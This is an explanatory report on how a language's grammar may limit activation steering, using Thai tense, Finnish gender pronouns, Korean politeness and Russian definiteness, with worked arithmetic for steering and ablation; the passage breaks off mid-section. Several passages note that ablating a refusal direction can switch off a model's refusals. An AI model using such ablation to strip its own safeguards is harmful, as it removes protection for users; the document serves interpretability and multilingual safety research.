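# How a language's grammar limits activation steering and safety interventions

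## What steering is, and why grammar might limit it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. As the model runs, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts and behaviours, such as the past tense, a cheerful tone and the tendency to decline a harmful request, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. Researchers find such a direction by comparing texts, then add it to the activations or remove it from them to shift the output. Most researchers compare English texts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of the mechanism behind refusals have dealt mainly with English, though people use the same models in languages with quite different grammars. It is an open question whether a direction found in English also works in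 a language that expresses the same concept differently.

Tense in Thai is one example. Suppose a researcher writes pairs of English sentences, one in the past ("I ate there") and one in the present ("I eat there"), and computes the direction that separates them. Adding this direction while the model is writing English should turn "eat" into "ate". The researcher then adds the same direction while the model is writing Thai. In the Thai sentence *chan kin thi nan*, the verb *kin* never changes form, so the sentence can mean "I eat there", "I am eating there", "I will eat there" or "I ate there", depending on context. A speaker can make the time explicit by adding *mueawan*, "yesterday", or a marker such as *laeo*, "already", but in casual speech often adds nothing.

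The English direction's expected effect here isn't obvious. It might make the model insert a word for "yesterday". It might do nothing, because it mostly encodes facts about English verb forms. Or it might change the time that the model's activations represent but leave the sentence unchanged, since those four words are already a correct way to say that the meal happened in the past.

### Activations, directions and the arithmetic of steering

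A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector that came in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of overwriting it, later layers can use anything added from outside at a middle layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called its activation, written h. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models used in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), h has 1,600 numbers.

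Turner and colleagues computed a direction from as little as one contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the concept. They ran the model on "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and subtracted the second activation from the first. Later work mostly averages over many texts. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), for example, fills a template with 100 different subjects to get pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", identical up to the last word. The texts need not come in pairs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones that had nothing else in common. Either way the formula is a difference of means:

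v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and past-tense sentences averaged (5, 2) while present-tense sentences averaged (1, 2). Then v, the difference between the averages, is (4, 0). Steering an activation of (1, 3) with α = ½ gives (3, 3). The first number moves toward the past-tense average and the second doesn't change. Researchers choose α and the layer by trial and error, and usually settle on a layer near the middle. If α is too large, it pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces, and the text deteriorates.

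Ablation removes a direction instead of adding it:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, and the dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along v̂. Subtracting (h·v̂)v̂ from h leaves an activation with no component along v̂. In the two-number example, v̂ = (1, 0), and ablation turns (1, 3) into (0, 3). Arditi and colleagues add a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token position, which stops later layers from adding it back.

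A direction can also come from a probe, which is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from the activation. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trains one to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement using the activation at the verb. The classifier learns one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights also form a vector, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steers with such a vector instead of a difference of means. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025), in *TenseLoC*, give this limit as their reason for intervening on activations as well as probing them.

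Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction, under the constraint that only a few features are active for any one token:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The vectors d are fixed after training, b is a constant offset, and nearly all of the strengths a are zero at any moment. Researchers look for a feature that is active on, say, past-tense verbs, and steer by multiplying its strength by a factor above or below one. The language of the training text also matters. Tumurchuluun and colleagues used one set of autoencoders trained mostly on English text. They expected its features to carry over poorly to other languages, and trained a second set on Wikipedia articles in seven languages.

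Written instructions can also control a model's everyday behavior, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that none of the steering methods it compares offers a better balance of effect and side effects. Steering also matters for safety because the same operations can switch off a model's refusals. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) cites work that uses them to make refusal more selective and harder to circumvent. If such a safeguard works only in English, it doesn't protect people who use the model in other languages.

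### The argument from grammar

The case for expecting trouble in other languages has four premises.

1. A direction captures whatever differs systematically between the two sets of texts.
2. What differs between them depends on how the source language expresses the concept.
3. A model represents a concept differently in languages that express it differently.
4. An intervention works in a target language only if its direction overlaps with what the model uses there.

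Conclusion: directions found in English work less well in languages that express the concept otherwise.

Premise 1 is nearly a fact of arithmetic. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever both sets of texts share equally and keeps whatever differs, whether the difference is intended or accidental. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the result as the main direction that separates the two datasets, which is more careful than calling it "the direction of the concept". Xenos and colleagues list topic, writing style and length among the unintended differences it can include. In the two-number example, suppose the past-tense sentences were also longer and length affected the second number, so that their average was (5, 5), compared with the other set's (1, 2). Then v = (4, 3), and steering toward the past tense also steers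 toward length.

A steering direction can unintentionally capture a formal feature of its examples, such as an answer's letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, consider a direction computed from multiple-choice questions in which the answer "expected" always carries the letter C. If the direction raises the score of C, it may represent the meaning "expected" or only the letter. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when labels and outcomes go together in the examples, we should expect the difference vector to contain the label.

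Grammar can add an unintended feature of the same kind to the examples, as premise 2 asserts. A language may require speakers to mark a concept, offer optional words for it, or leave it to context. English requires speakers to mark the past. As Dahl and Velupillai point out in *The Past Tense*, "The temperature was below zero yesterday" needs "was" even though "yesterday" already gives the time. Anyone who writes English contrast pairs for past time will therefore change the verb form in nearly every pair, and the difference of means will include the verb form as well as the time. A Thai writer would add a word to create the contrast, or might have two identical sentences and no contrast to measure. Of the 222 languages in Dahl and Velupillai's sample, 88 have no grammatical marking of the past, so Thai is not unusual in this respect.

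Still, a direction that mixes time with English verb forms might work well in Thai, provided that the model also uses the part representing time when it processes Thai text. The verb-form part would then add nothing useful. Researchers could also reduce that part by choosing examples more carefully or by filtering the direction afterwards, as Xenos and colleagues do for topic and style. So the first two premises alone describe a flaw in the examples, which better examples might fix.

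Premise 3 concerns the model itself, and most of the disagreement is about this premise. The reason to believe it is that a model learns by predicting text. To predict English verbs, a model must distinguish past from present in almost every clause. Thai text requires this much less often, so training on Thai does less to make a model represent the distinction clearly at the verb. The model may instead represent it at time words or across the wider context. The reason to doubt the premise is that large models do not learn each language separately. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models share internal representations across languages, and often use English as an implicit intermediate step even when the input and output are in another language. If a model first converts Thai into a common internal form, differences in grammar may matter at the first and last layers but hardly at all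 in the middle layers, where steering usually takes place. The effect of grammar may well vary by concept, because the past tense is partly a grammatical category, while whether a request is harmful does not depend on the grammar of the language it is written in.

Premise 4 can be put in numbers. Let û be a vector of length one along which the model represents past time when it processes Thai, and let θ be the angle between û and the English direction v. Steering with αv moves the activation along û by

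α‖v‖ cos θ

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If the two directions coincide, cos θ = 1 and the whole push counts. For the contaminated vector (4, 3) from the example above, and a Thai direction of (1, 0), cos θ = 0.8 and four-fifths of it counts. At right angles none of it does. A researcher can make up for a poor match by raising α, but this also enlarges the part of the push that points elsewhere, and with it the damage to the text.

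Ablation is more sensitive than steering to a mismatch between directions. If an activation lies along û and the researcher ablates v̂, this removes a cos² θ share of the signal. With cos θ = 0.8, that is 64%, so more than a third of the Thai signal survives. With cos θ = 0.3, steering still delivers 30% of its push, while ablation removes only 9%. Ablation also has no coefficient α that the researcher could raise to compensate. By this reasoning, a mismatch between languages should show sooner when researchers try to remove a concept than when they try to add one.

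The calculation assumes that the model uses one straight direction for the concept in Thai, and that later layers respond in proportion to it. Either assumption could be false. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering becomes unreliable when no coherent direction represents the target behaviour, which may be true of concepts that a language leaves to context. If so, a direction computed from Thai text would fail too, and using English would not be the cause. A fair test therefore needs a direction computed from the target language for comparison. It also needs a measure that can detect success. Counting past-tense verb forms would not work for Thai, which has none. For grammatical agreement, Rahbar adds one language's direction while the model processes text in another, and checks whether this strengthens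 the model's preference for a grammatical sentence over its ungrammatical version.

This conclusion is about how languages compare on a single concept, not whether Turkish or Thai is hard to steer in general. Turkish inflects its verbs for the past, as English does, so an English tense direction should work better in Turkish than in Thai. But Turkish verbs also mark whether the speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it or inferred it, and English has no verb form for this distinction from which to find a steering direction.

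The main rival explanation is that an intervention may fail in another language because the model knows that language less well. Wang and colleagues note that English dominates the text models learn from. A shortage of training data should weaken most concepts in a language, whereas grammar should not affect concepts that the language marks the way English does.

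## Four ways a language can express a concept

To separate the effect of grammar from that of scarce training data, researchers need a way to decide whether two languages mark a concept in the same way. They usually start from the 1959 essay *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, in which Jakobson argued that languages differ mainly in what they require speakers to say, and hardly at all in what they allow.

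Jakobson's example is the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to find out whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian has different verb and noun forms for each case. The Russian sentence doesn't show whether the English was "a worker" or "the worker", or "hired" or "have hired". If translators passed the sentence back and forth without context, its original content could disappear completely. Jakobson repeats a colleague's comparison of this loss to a series of bad currency exchanges.

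### The four types and their tests

A concept has grammatical encoding in a language if the grammar requires speakers to mark it whenever it is relevant. It has lexical encoding if speakers express it with optional words. It has contextual encoding if no word or form is reserved for it and hearers infer it from the situation, earlier sentences or word order. A concept has no settled means of expression if the language has no form or customary word for it and hearers don't routinely infer it. Kibort writes in *Tense* that Yidiny, an Australian language, has no separate words for "today" and "now". A speaker who needed the distinction would presumably have to describe it.

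Three questions sort most cases:

| Encoding | Must speakers express it, even when it is already clear? | Is there a small, closed set of forms? | What happens if speakers leave it out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | Yes | Yes | The sentence is wrong, or means something else | Past time in English |
| Lexical | No | Usually not | The sentence is correct but less specific | Thai words for "yesterday" or "last year" |
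| Contextual | No | No form reserved for it | There is nothing to leave out, and hearers infer it | "A" or "the" in Russian |
| No settled means | No | No | There is nothing to leave out, and hearers rarely infer it | "Today" or "now" in Yidiny |

The test of obligation applies to the choice between forms rather than to any single form. Boye (2020), in the mailing-list discussion *Innovation of functional categories*, points out that a speaker who uses an indicative verb has to pick either the past or the present tense, though neither is obligatory in itself.

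A concept can have a closed set of forms without being grammatical. Kibort follows the linguist Bernard Comrie in ordering expressions of time by how many a language can have. Phrases such as "five minutes after John left" are potentially unlimited, single words such as "yesterday" are fewer, and tenses are fewest. But ordinary vocabulary can also form small sets. Slobin (2020), in the same discussion as Boye, gives the example of basic verbs of gait, such as "walk", "run" and "crawl", though English speakers don't have to mention how someone moved.

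Omission is the hardest test to apply, because the absence of a marker can itself express a meaning. The English noun "cat" has no ending that means "one", yet hearers understand "the cat" to mean only one cat. Linguists call this a meaningful zero. One way to recognise it is to ask what hearers conclude when the marker is missing. The absence is itself a marker if they conclude that the opposite value holds, whereas the marker is optional if they conclude nothing.

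### Tense, gender, politeness and definiteness

The examples below give the original sentence, a word-by-word gloss and a translation. Capitals in a gloss stand for grammatical pieces.

English speakers must choose between "she is reading a book" and "she read a book". Vittrant (2023), in *Les langues d'Asie, une complexité cachée*, gives the Thai equivalents:

- *khǎw àan nǎngsɨ̌ɨ*: he/she – read – book. "He/she is reading a book" or "He/she read a book."
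- *toonníi khǎw àan nǎngsɨ̌ɨ*: now – he/she – read – book. "He/she is reading a book now."
- *khǎw àan nǎngsɨ̌ɨ lɛ́ɛw*: he/she – read – book – COMPLETED. "He/she read a book."

The bare sentence leaves the time to context, while the other two express it with optional words. Most languages that can leave a concept to context also have words for it, so whether the encoding counts as contextual or lexical depends on how often speakers add those words. Grammatical encoding is easier to distinguish, although some languages have optional tense-like markers. Kibort cites a classification that puts Navajo in this intermediate group, with English on one side and Thai and Mandarin on the other.

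The Thai pronoun *khǎw* also leaves out whether the person is male or female. Finnish has the same kind of pronoun, *hän*, which Finland.fi's *What is hän?* describes as covering women, men and people of other genders alike:

- *Hän soitti*: he/she – call-PAST. "He called" or "She called."
- *Nainen soitti*: woman – call-PAST. "The woman called" or "A woman called."

A Finnish speaker can specify gender with a noun such as *nainen*, "woman", but doesn't have to. An English speaker must choose between "he" and "she" unless they repeat a name, use a noun such as "the teacher" or say "they". Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, classes English among the languages that distinguish gender only in the third person singular, and most languages in her sample don't distinguish gender in their pronouns at all. The four labels apply to individual concepts, not to whole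 languages. In the Finnish sentence *hän soitti*, "he or she called", the verb marks the past as strictly as an English verb does, even though the pronoun leaves gender unspecified.

In Korean, verb endings mark politeness towards the hearer. Ceong and Saxon (2020), in *Addressee Honorifics as Allocutive Agreement in Japanese and Korean*, give a pair of sentences that both mean "It started to rain":

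- *Pi-ka o-ki sicakhay-ss-supni-ta*: rain-SUBJECT – coming – begin-PAST-POLITE-STATEMENT.
- *Pi-ka o-ki sicakhay-ss-ta*: rain-SUBJECT – coming – begin-PAST-STATEMENT.

The sentence without *-supni-* presents speaker and hearer as close, which can seriously offend the wrong person. Ceong and Saxon therefore treat the missing ending as a meaningful zero and conclude that speakers have to decide whether to use *-supni-* in every utterance, even though it would look optional on a simple omission test because both sentences are grammatical. *Corpus-based analysis of honorifics in Korean and its pedagogical implication* finds that speakers switch between polite and familiar styles within a conversation as their attitude to what the other person has said changes, so rank does not fix the decision in advance.

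English has no such ending. Its speakers can say "Close the window" or "Could you close the window?", and a remark about rain needs no politeness marker. Kibort, in *Respect*, assumes that every language has ways of being polite, though only some have special forms for it. A language can also combine the two methods. Korean has its own "could you" formula, *haycwul swu issnayo*, which itself ends in a polite ending, *-yo*. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*, include this formula among the request patterns for a banking chatbot.

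Definiteness is the difference between "a book" and "the book". A noun phrase is definite if the hearer can tell which thing it refers to. APiCS's *Definite articles* illustrates this with a speaker who has just bought a bicycle and goes on to mention "the saddle", which the hearer can identify without having heard of it before. English speakers normally have to put an article or another determiner before a singular noun such as "book". Russian has no articles, and the order of words often does similar work:

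- *Kniga na stole*: book – on – table. "The book is on the table."
- *Na stole kniga*: on – table – book. "There is a book on the table."

Russian speakers tend to put what the hearer already knows first and what is new last, so a hearer infers that *kniga* ("book") at the start of a sentence means a particular, familiar book. Stress on a word can reverse this inference, which makes it contextual encoding rather than a rule. Kibort's *Definiteness* distinguishes identifiability, which is the meaning, from definiteness, which is the grammatical form some languages give it. Russian speakers convey identifiability without that form.

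### Hard cases

English "will" resembles a future tense but is not obligatory, since "The train leaves at six tomorrow" is correct without it. "Will" also has uses unrelated to the future. It marks a guess about the present in "That will be the postman", said when the doorbell rings, and it can mark a refusal in "He won't listen". For these reasons many linguists class it with modal verbs such as "may" and "must". Kibort notes that grammatical markers seldom express only location in time. The English past tense, for example, can also express politeness, as the past form "could" does in "Could you close the window?"

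Mandarin *le* after a verb invites a similar mistake. It often appears where English has a past tense, as in *wǒ chī le fàn* (I – eat – LE – meal), "I ate". But it can also appear in a sentence about the future:

- *míngtiān wǒ chī le fàn jiù zǒu*: tomorrow – I – eat – LE – meal – then – leave. "Tomorrow I'll leave once I've eaten."

Here *le* marks aspect, showing that the meal was complete before the departure. Kibort, in *Aspect*, defines aspect as a view of how a situation unfolds internally, whereas tense relates the situation to another point in time, usually the moment of speaking. A researcher who used *le* to label Mandarin sentences as past would therefore mislabel some of them. Thai *lɛ́ɛw* also marks aspect, though it leads hearers to a past reading in Vittrant's example.

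The tests can also disagree with each other. In *The languages of Mainland Southeast Asia and their typological characteristics*, Bisang (2012) reports that tense and aspect markers in many of the region's languages have lost most of the qualities of ordinary words without becoming obligatory. This report treats these markers as lexical encoding because the argument about steering depends on how often speakers have to express a concept, though a linguist may well call them grammatical. In *Theoretical implications of grammaticalization phenomena*, Lehmann (1993) treats the boundary between vocabulary and grammar as fluid. He places the English word "risk" on the vocabulary side, the ending "-ed" on the grammar side and "from" near the border.

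Speakers can usually express a concept even if their language's grammar doesn't mark it. Jakobson held that people can convey any experience in any existing language, if necessary by describing it. When people began writing in Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, they called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Missing grammar is no harder to work around than missing vocabulary. Old Russian had a special form for exactly two of something, and English translators simply write "two brothers". The anthropologist Franz Boas also argued that having few obligatory categories doesn't make speech obscure, because speakers can add explanatory words when they need them (reproduced in Zaefferer 1995, in *Sum*).

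Translation is harder when the target language's grammar requires information that the original leaves out. "She has brothers" doesn't specify whether she has two or more, so a translator into a language with separate forms for "two" and "more than two" must guess, ask, or write out "either two or more than two". Jakobson did consider poetry untranslatable, because its grammatical forms carry associations of their own. Boris Pasternak's title *My Sister Life* is natural in Russian, where the word for life is feminine, but the Czech word is masculine, and the title drove his Czech translator to despair.

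### Word structure, script and culture

Encoding type is different from morphological type, which describes how a language builds its words. In isolating languages, such as Vietnamese, words rarely change form. Agglutinative languages, such as Korean and Finnish, string together endings that mostly have one meaning each. Fusional languages, such as Russian, combine several meanings in one ending. Morphological type does not determine which concepts speakers must express. Yemba, a language of Cameroon, expresses tense mainly with separate auxiliary words, but Kibort still counts it as grammatical tense. English articles are also separate words, and the grammar still requires them. Finnish nouns and verbs have many endings, but none marks gender.

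A set of languages that varies in word structure may therefore not vary in encoding at all. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) studied sentence representations in seven languages, chosen partly to cover different morphological types. They observe that some languages negate a sentence with a particle, some with an affix and some with an auxiliary. The form of negation varies across the sample, but speakers of all seven languages have to express it, because a sentence without the negative means the opposite.

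A language's script is also independent of how it encodes a concept. Vietnamese uses Latin letters, while Thai and Burmese each have their own script, but Vittrant shows sentences from all three in which the same verb phrase is used for different times. In Burmese, "it is hot in April" and "it was hot last month too" contain an identical verb phrase, with an ending that marks the situation as real but not as present or past. English and Russian use different alphabets, but both mark the past on the verb. Script can still affect a model because it changes how the model splits text into tokens. If steering works worse in Thai than in English, either script or tense could be responsible, and comparing Thai with Vietnamese would help separate the two.

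People have long confused grammar with culture. Vittrant recounts how nineteenth-century scholars ranked languages by their inflections and used the ranking to judge how developed their speakers were. Ernest Renan pointed out that Chinese was a problem for this view, because a highly developed civilisation had used a language with almost no inflection. Milder versions of the idea survive. Finland.fi presents *hän* as a pronoun that "treats everyone equally", but a pronoun cannot show how Finnish speakers think about gender, and Engelberg's *Finnish. The communication of gender in Finnish* investigates male generics and covert male bias in the same language. People can make the same mistake about politeness. Freenor and Alvarez describe it as dependent on context and culturally variable, which is true of when people are polite, but Japanese grammar also requires speakers to choose between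 polite and plain verb forms.

### Why obligatory marking might matter to a model

Premise 3, that a model represents a concept differently in languages that express it differently, depends on how often text in each language makes the model track the concept. Suppose an English corpus and a Thai corpus each contain 1,000 clauses about past events. Nearly all the English clauses have a past-tense form. If the Thai writers add a time expression to 300 of theirs, the model has 300 explicit signs of past time to learn from, in varied forms such as "yesterday", "last year" and "already". The English signs are more numerous and more regular, because a few endings and irregular forms recur at the same place in the clause.

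Redundancy may also help. After "Last year I", an English model has to predict a past-tense verb, so training rewards it for carrying information about time forward to the verb. If this hypothesis is right, obligatory marking leads to a clearer and more consistent direction for the concept. Jakobson similarly thought that a language constantly draws its speakers' attention to whatever it requires them to express.

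There are good reasons to doubt this. A model could learn to put "-ed" after "last year" as a surface pattern, without any general representation of past time. Leaving things to context may also require more inference from a model. To continue a Thai story sensibly, it has to work out whether the meal has already happened without the help of a verb ending. Bisang calls this burden of inference "hidden complexity". Whether a marker is obligatory also depends on the kind of text. Ceong and Saxon note that the Korean form without a politeness marker can be neutral in writing that addresses nobody in particular, so a model that learned mostly from such writing would see fewer real choices between politeness forms than a Korean child hears.

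Frequent marking also does not guarantee that a model learns what governs it. Turkish past-tense verb endings regularly distinguish direct from indirect knowledge. However, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) found that most of the ten models tested did not reliably match native speakers' choice of ending when a source became more or less trustworthy. Some of those models were small or often failed to follow the instructions, so the result does not refute the hypothesis. A cleaner test would compare an obligatory and an optional concept within one language, where the script and amount of training text are the same, although one of the concepts might be harder to learn.

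## How grammar shapes the examples from which a direction is found

"He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" make a good English contrast pair for a person's gender because they differ only in the pronoun. In Finnish both become *Hän on lääkäri*. The model computes the same activations both times, so their difference is a vector of zeros, which can't serve as a steering direction at any layer or strength α. A probe couldn't learn gender from the pair either, since the same sentence would have both labels, "man" and "woman". The model may still represent gender when a Finnish text expresses it, for instance with the word *nainen*, "woman".

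### Pairs that collapse in translation

Researchers who study gender bias have run into this problem repeatedly, because a common bias test compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in gender. For *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022) wanted to translate an English collection of such pairs into four languages. They found that "He is a pilot" and "She is a pilot" would typically become the same sentence in Indonesian, and that Thai speakers mostly leave the pronoun out. In German, the two sentences can instead differ in too many words. "He is the doctor here" and "She is the doctor here" become *Er ist der Arzt hier* and *Sie ist die Ärztin hier*, which share only *ist* and *hier*.

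They solved this by using names that only men or only women have. "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot" still differ after translation, when the translator substitutes names common in the target language. This produced 212 pairs in English, German, Finnish, Indonesian and Thai. They did not rely on words with a built-in gender, such as "mother" and "wife", because this would have excluded topics such as work and sport.

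*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 studies of bias in multilingual and non-English models. When translating the pronouns made the two sentences in a pair identical, some teams replaced the pronouns with words like "man" and "woman", and others deleted the pair. In French, *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards* ("Women are talkative", "Men are talkative") differ in half their tokens, so one team rewrote such sentences with a phrase that stays the same for both. The review also suggests that identical pairs could easily go unnoticed. Of the 106 studies, 61 used at least some material adapted from an existing test, and the developers of 79 of the 124 tests reviewed left no explicit record of the problems they met in adapting to another language or culture.

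### What each kind of encoding adds to the difference

For a bias test, it is often enough that two sentences differ in gender and share most of their words. A steering direction, by premise 1, picks up every other difference as well. A Finnish writer could repair the collapsed pair in two ways:

- With nouns: *Mies on lääkäri* ("The man is a doctor") and *Nainen on lääkäri* ("The woman is a doctor").
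- With context: *Hän ajoi partansa. Hän on lääkäri.* ("He/she shaved his/her beard. He/she is a doctor.") and *Hän synnytti viime vuonna. Hän on lääkäri.* ("He/she gave birth last year. He/she is a doctor.")

The Finnish nouns *mies* ("man") and *nainen* ("woman") encode gender lexically. The difference between their activations contains gender, along with anything else that distinguishes the two words, such as the phrases in which each usually appears. The difference between English "he" and "she" also contains more than gender, but pronouns have little meaning beyond person, number and gender. Names probably add more, since "Olivia" also suggests an age and a nationality. If the examples indicate gender through context, such as shaving or childbirth, the difference also includes those topics, and steering with it might make the model write about babies.

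To see how much this could matter, suppose activations had three perpendicular axes, one for the concept, one for which word marks it and one for topic. The table gives a made-up difference for each kind of encoding, and "absent" stands for the collapsed pair.

| Encoding (invented numbers) | Difference (concept, word, topic) | Cosine with the grammatical difference | Push along the concept axis at length one | Share of the concept that ablation removes |
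|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | (1, 0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Lexical | (0.6, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Contextual | (0.5, 0.1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Absent | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | none | none |

The cosine of 0.67 is the dot product of the grammatical and lexical vectors, 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, divided by the product of their lengths, 1.02 × 1.17. The push is the concept component divided by the vector's length, so for the lexical vector it is 0.6 / 1.17 = 0.51. The last column is the square of the push, on the assumption that the model represents the concept exactly along the concept axis.

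Multiplying the lexical vector's strength by 1.9 would make it push as hard as the grammatical one, but it would then also push 1.6 along the word axis. These particular numbers don't follow from grammar. A well-chosen pair of Finnish nouns might have a word component of 0.3, which would make it nearly as good as the English pair.

Experiments in English suggest what the word component does. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) compares two vectors for steering a model from one word to a related one, for example from "treasury" to "bank". One is the difference between the words' embeddings, the starting vectors a model assigns to them. The other is built from lists of clues that never name either word: "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". On sentences that already called for the target word, the clue vector scored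 1.28 out of 2 and the embedding vector 0.43. The embedding vector also did about ten times as much damage to the model's predictions. It may have done worse partly because it came from the input but was added at a later layer, where the model could represent words differently.

The clue lists are a kind of contextual encoding, so a contextual pair can give a useful direction. These lists worked because both include "money" and "finance", which keeps the topic nearly constant. Only about a quarter of the generated pairs passed the filtering. The Finnish sentences about beards and babies would need similar filtering.

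*From Stories to Features* (2026) also distinguishes concepts from the words associated with them. Its experiments steered Qwen3-8B with directions for 20 pairs of opposed concepts and counted words typical of the target concept. At the highest steering strength, these words' share of the output was on average more than double the share without steering, but the increase correlated only weakly (0.36) with how well the steering worked. A direction can apparently make a model use a concept's typical vocabulary without making the output express the concept much more.

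### Translation, word splitting and token position

Translation can also add a difference that the original pair didn't have. Suppose a researcher contrasts Turkish sentences about doctors and nurses that use the pronoun *o*, which means both "he" and "she". *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) reports that Google Translate translated such sentences into English with stereotyped pronouns, such as "She is a nurse". The English pair may then differ in gender as well as occupation.

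The way a model splits words into tokens adds further differences between the sentences in a pair. It might store German *Arzt* as one token and *Ärztin* as two or three, so that the sentences differ in length as well as gender. In the *AutoLexSteer* experiments, Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose clue lists differed by more than two tokens, since a classifier could tell such lists apart by length alone. Length also matters if researchers average activations over all the tokens in a text, as Xenos and colleagues do, because a difference at one token then counts for less in a longer text. Steinborn and colleagues' sentences have the same content in each language but average 10 words in Finnish, 13 in English and 16 in Thai.

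Researchers who don't average have to choose a token at which to read the activation. The activation at a token contains information only about that token and the ones before it. In "She is a doctor", the pronoun comes first, so it can affect the activation at every later word. In the Korean sentence about rain in the previous section, the politeness ending comes at the end of the last word, so earlier activations can't reflect it. If a researcher reads both languages at the final token, the Korean activation is at or next to the politeness ending, while the English one contains whatever the model has carried forward from the start of the sentence.

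Braun and colleagues measured how much such choices change a direction within a single language. They built vectors from the same English questions in seven prompt formats. For some formats they read the activation at the answer, and for others just before it. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), explains that a model does different work when it produces an answer than when it produces the token after the answer. A cosine of 0.45 between an English and a Finnish direction would be well within this range, so it would not by itself be evidence that grammar makes a difference.

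The seven kinds of vector also steered about equally well on average, so a low cosine between two vectors is weak evidence that transfer will fail. Two vectors can both push the model the right way even if they are nearly perpendicular. For example, if each has a cosine of 0.26 with the direction the model uses, and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. A fair comparison between languages therefore has to use the same prompt format and reading position, and to measure the effect of steering as well as the angle.

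### Unreliable directions within English

Steering often fails even when the examples and the test are both in English. Braun and colleagues tested it on 36 datasets of questions, each about one behaviour or attitude of an AI assistant. One dataset, on the preference for immediate rewards, includes a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. In the standard format, they attached the impatient answer to one copy of the question and the patient answer to the other. They then averaged the differences in activation over 250 questions to get a vector, using the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat. On 500 new questions, they checked whether adding this vector raised the model's score for the answer they wanted relative to the other.

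The average effect was positive for every prompt format, but on about a third of the test questions the vector pushed the model the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Good datasets differed from bad ones mainly in how well their pairs agreed. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement as the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the average difference. When these cosines were high, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. In a longer account, Braun finds that consistent datasets need fewer examples, though in most datasets the vector from about 150 pairs already had a cosine of at least 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs.

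This suggests that the differences between past and present sentences should agree more in English than in Thai, because English past-tense forms are more regular than Thai time words. The differences should agree least in contextual pairs, which change topic each time. Braun and colleagues' questions are all in English, so their results can't confirm this, but it would be easy to check because the same agreement score can be computed in each language before any steering.

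Steering can fail for reasons unrelated to the examples. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see how often the correct answer was already the top prediction there. Across 24 concepts, this score correlated with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored near zero and hardly responded to steering. According to Billa, no steering method can work at a layer where the model doesn't yet represent the concept, so better contrast pairs wouldn't help.

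Billa found this pattern only with carefully matched examples, which had two possible answers, groups of equal size and consistent sentence templates. Across five sets of tasks with different formats, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A comparison between English and Finnish with poorly matched examples could similarly miss an effect of grammar. The method also requires each answer to be a single token, which would rule out many Finnish words because models often split long inflected words into several tokens.

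### When averaging cancels the unwanted parts

An obvious objection is that researchers rarely rely on one pair, and that averaging over many varied pairs should cancel whatever is accidental. To see when this is true, write the difference for pair number i as

dᵢ = c + a + eᵢ

where c is the concept, a is anything else that differs in the same way in every pair, and eᵢ is peculiar to that pair. If the eᵢ are independent and average to zero, their contribution to the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 pairs reduce it to a tenth. The part a stays the same however many pairs there are. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on the part that shrinks. It describes a direction from a single example as noisy, because it includes features of that example's wording, and uses many examples to isolate what they have in common.

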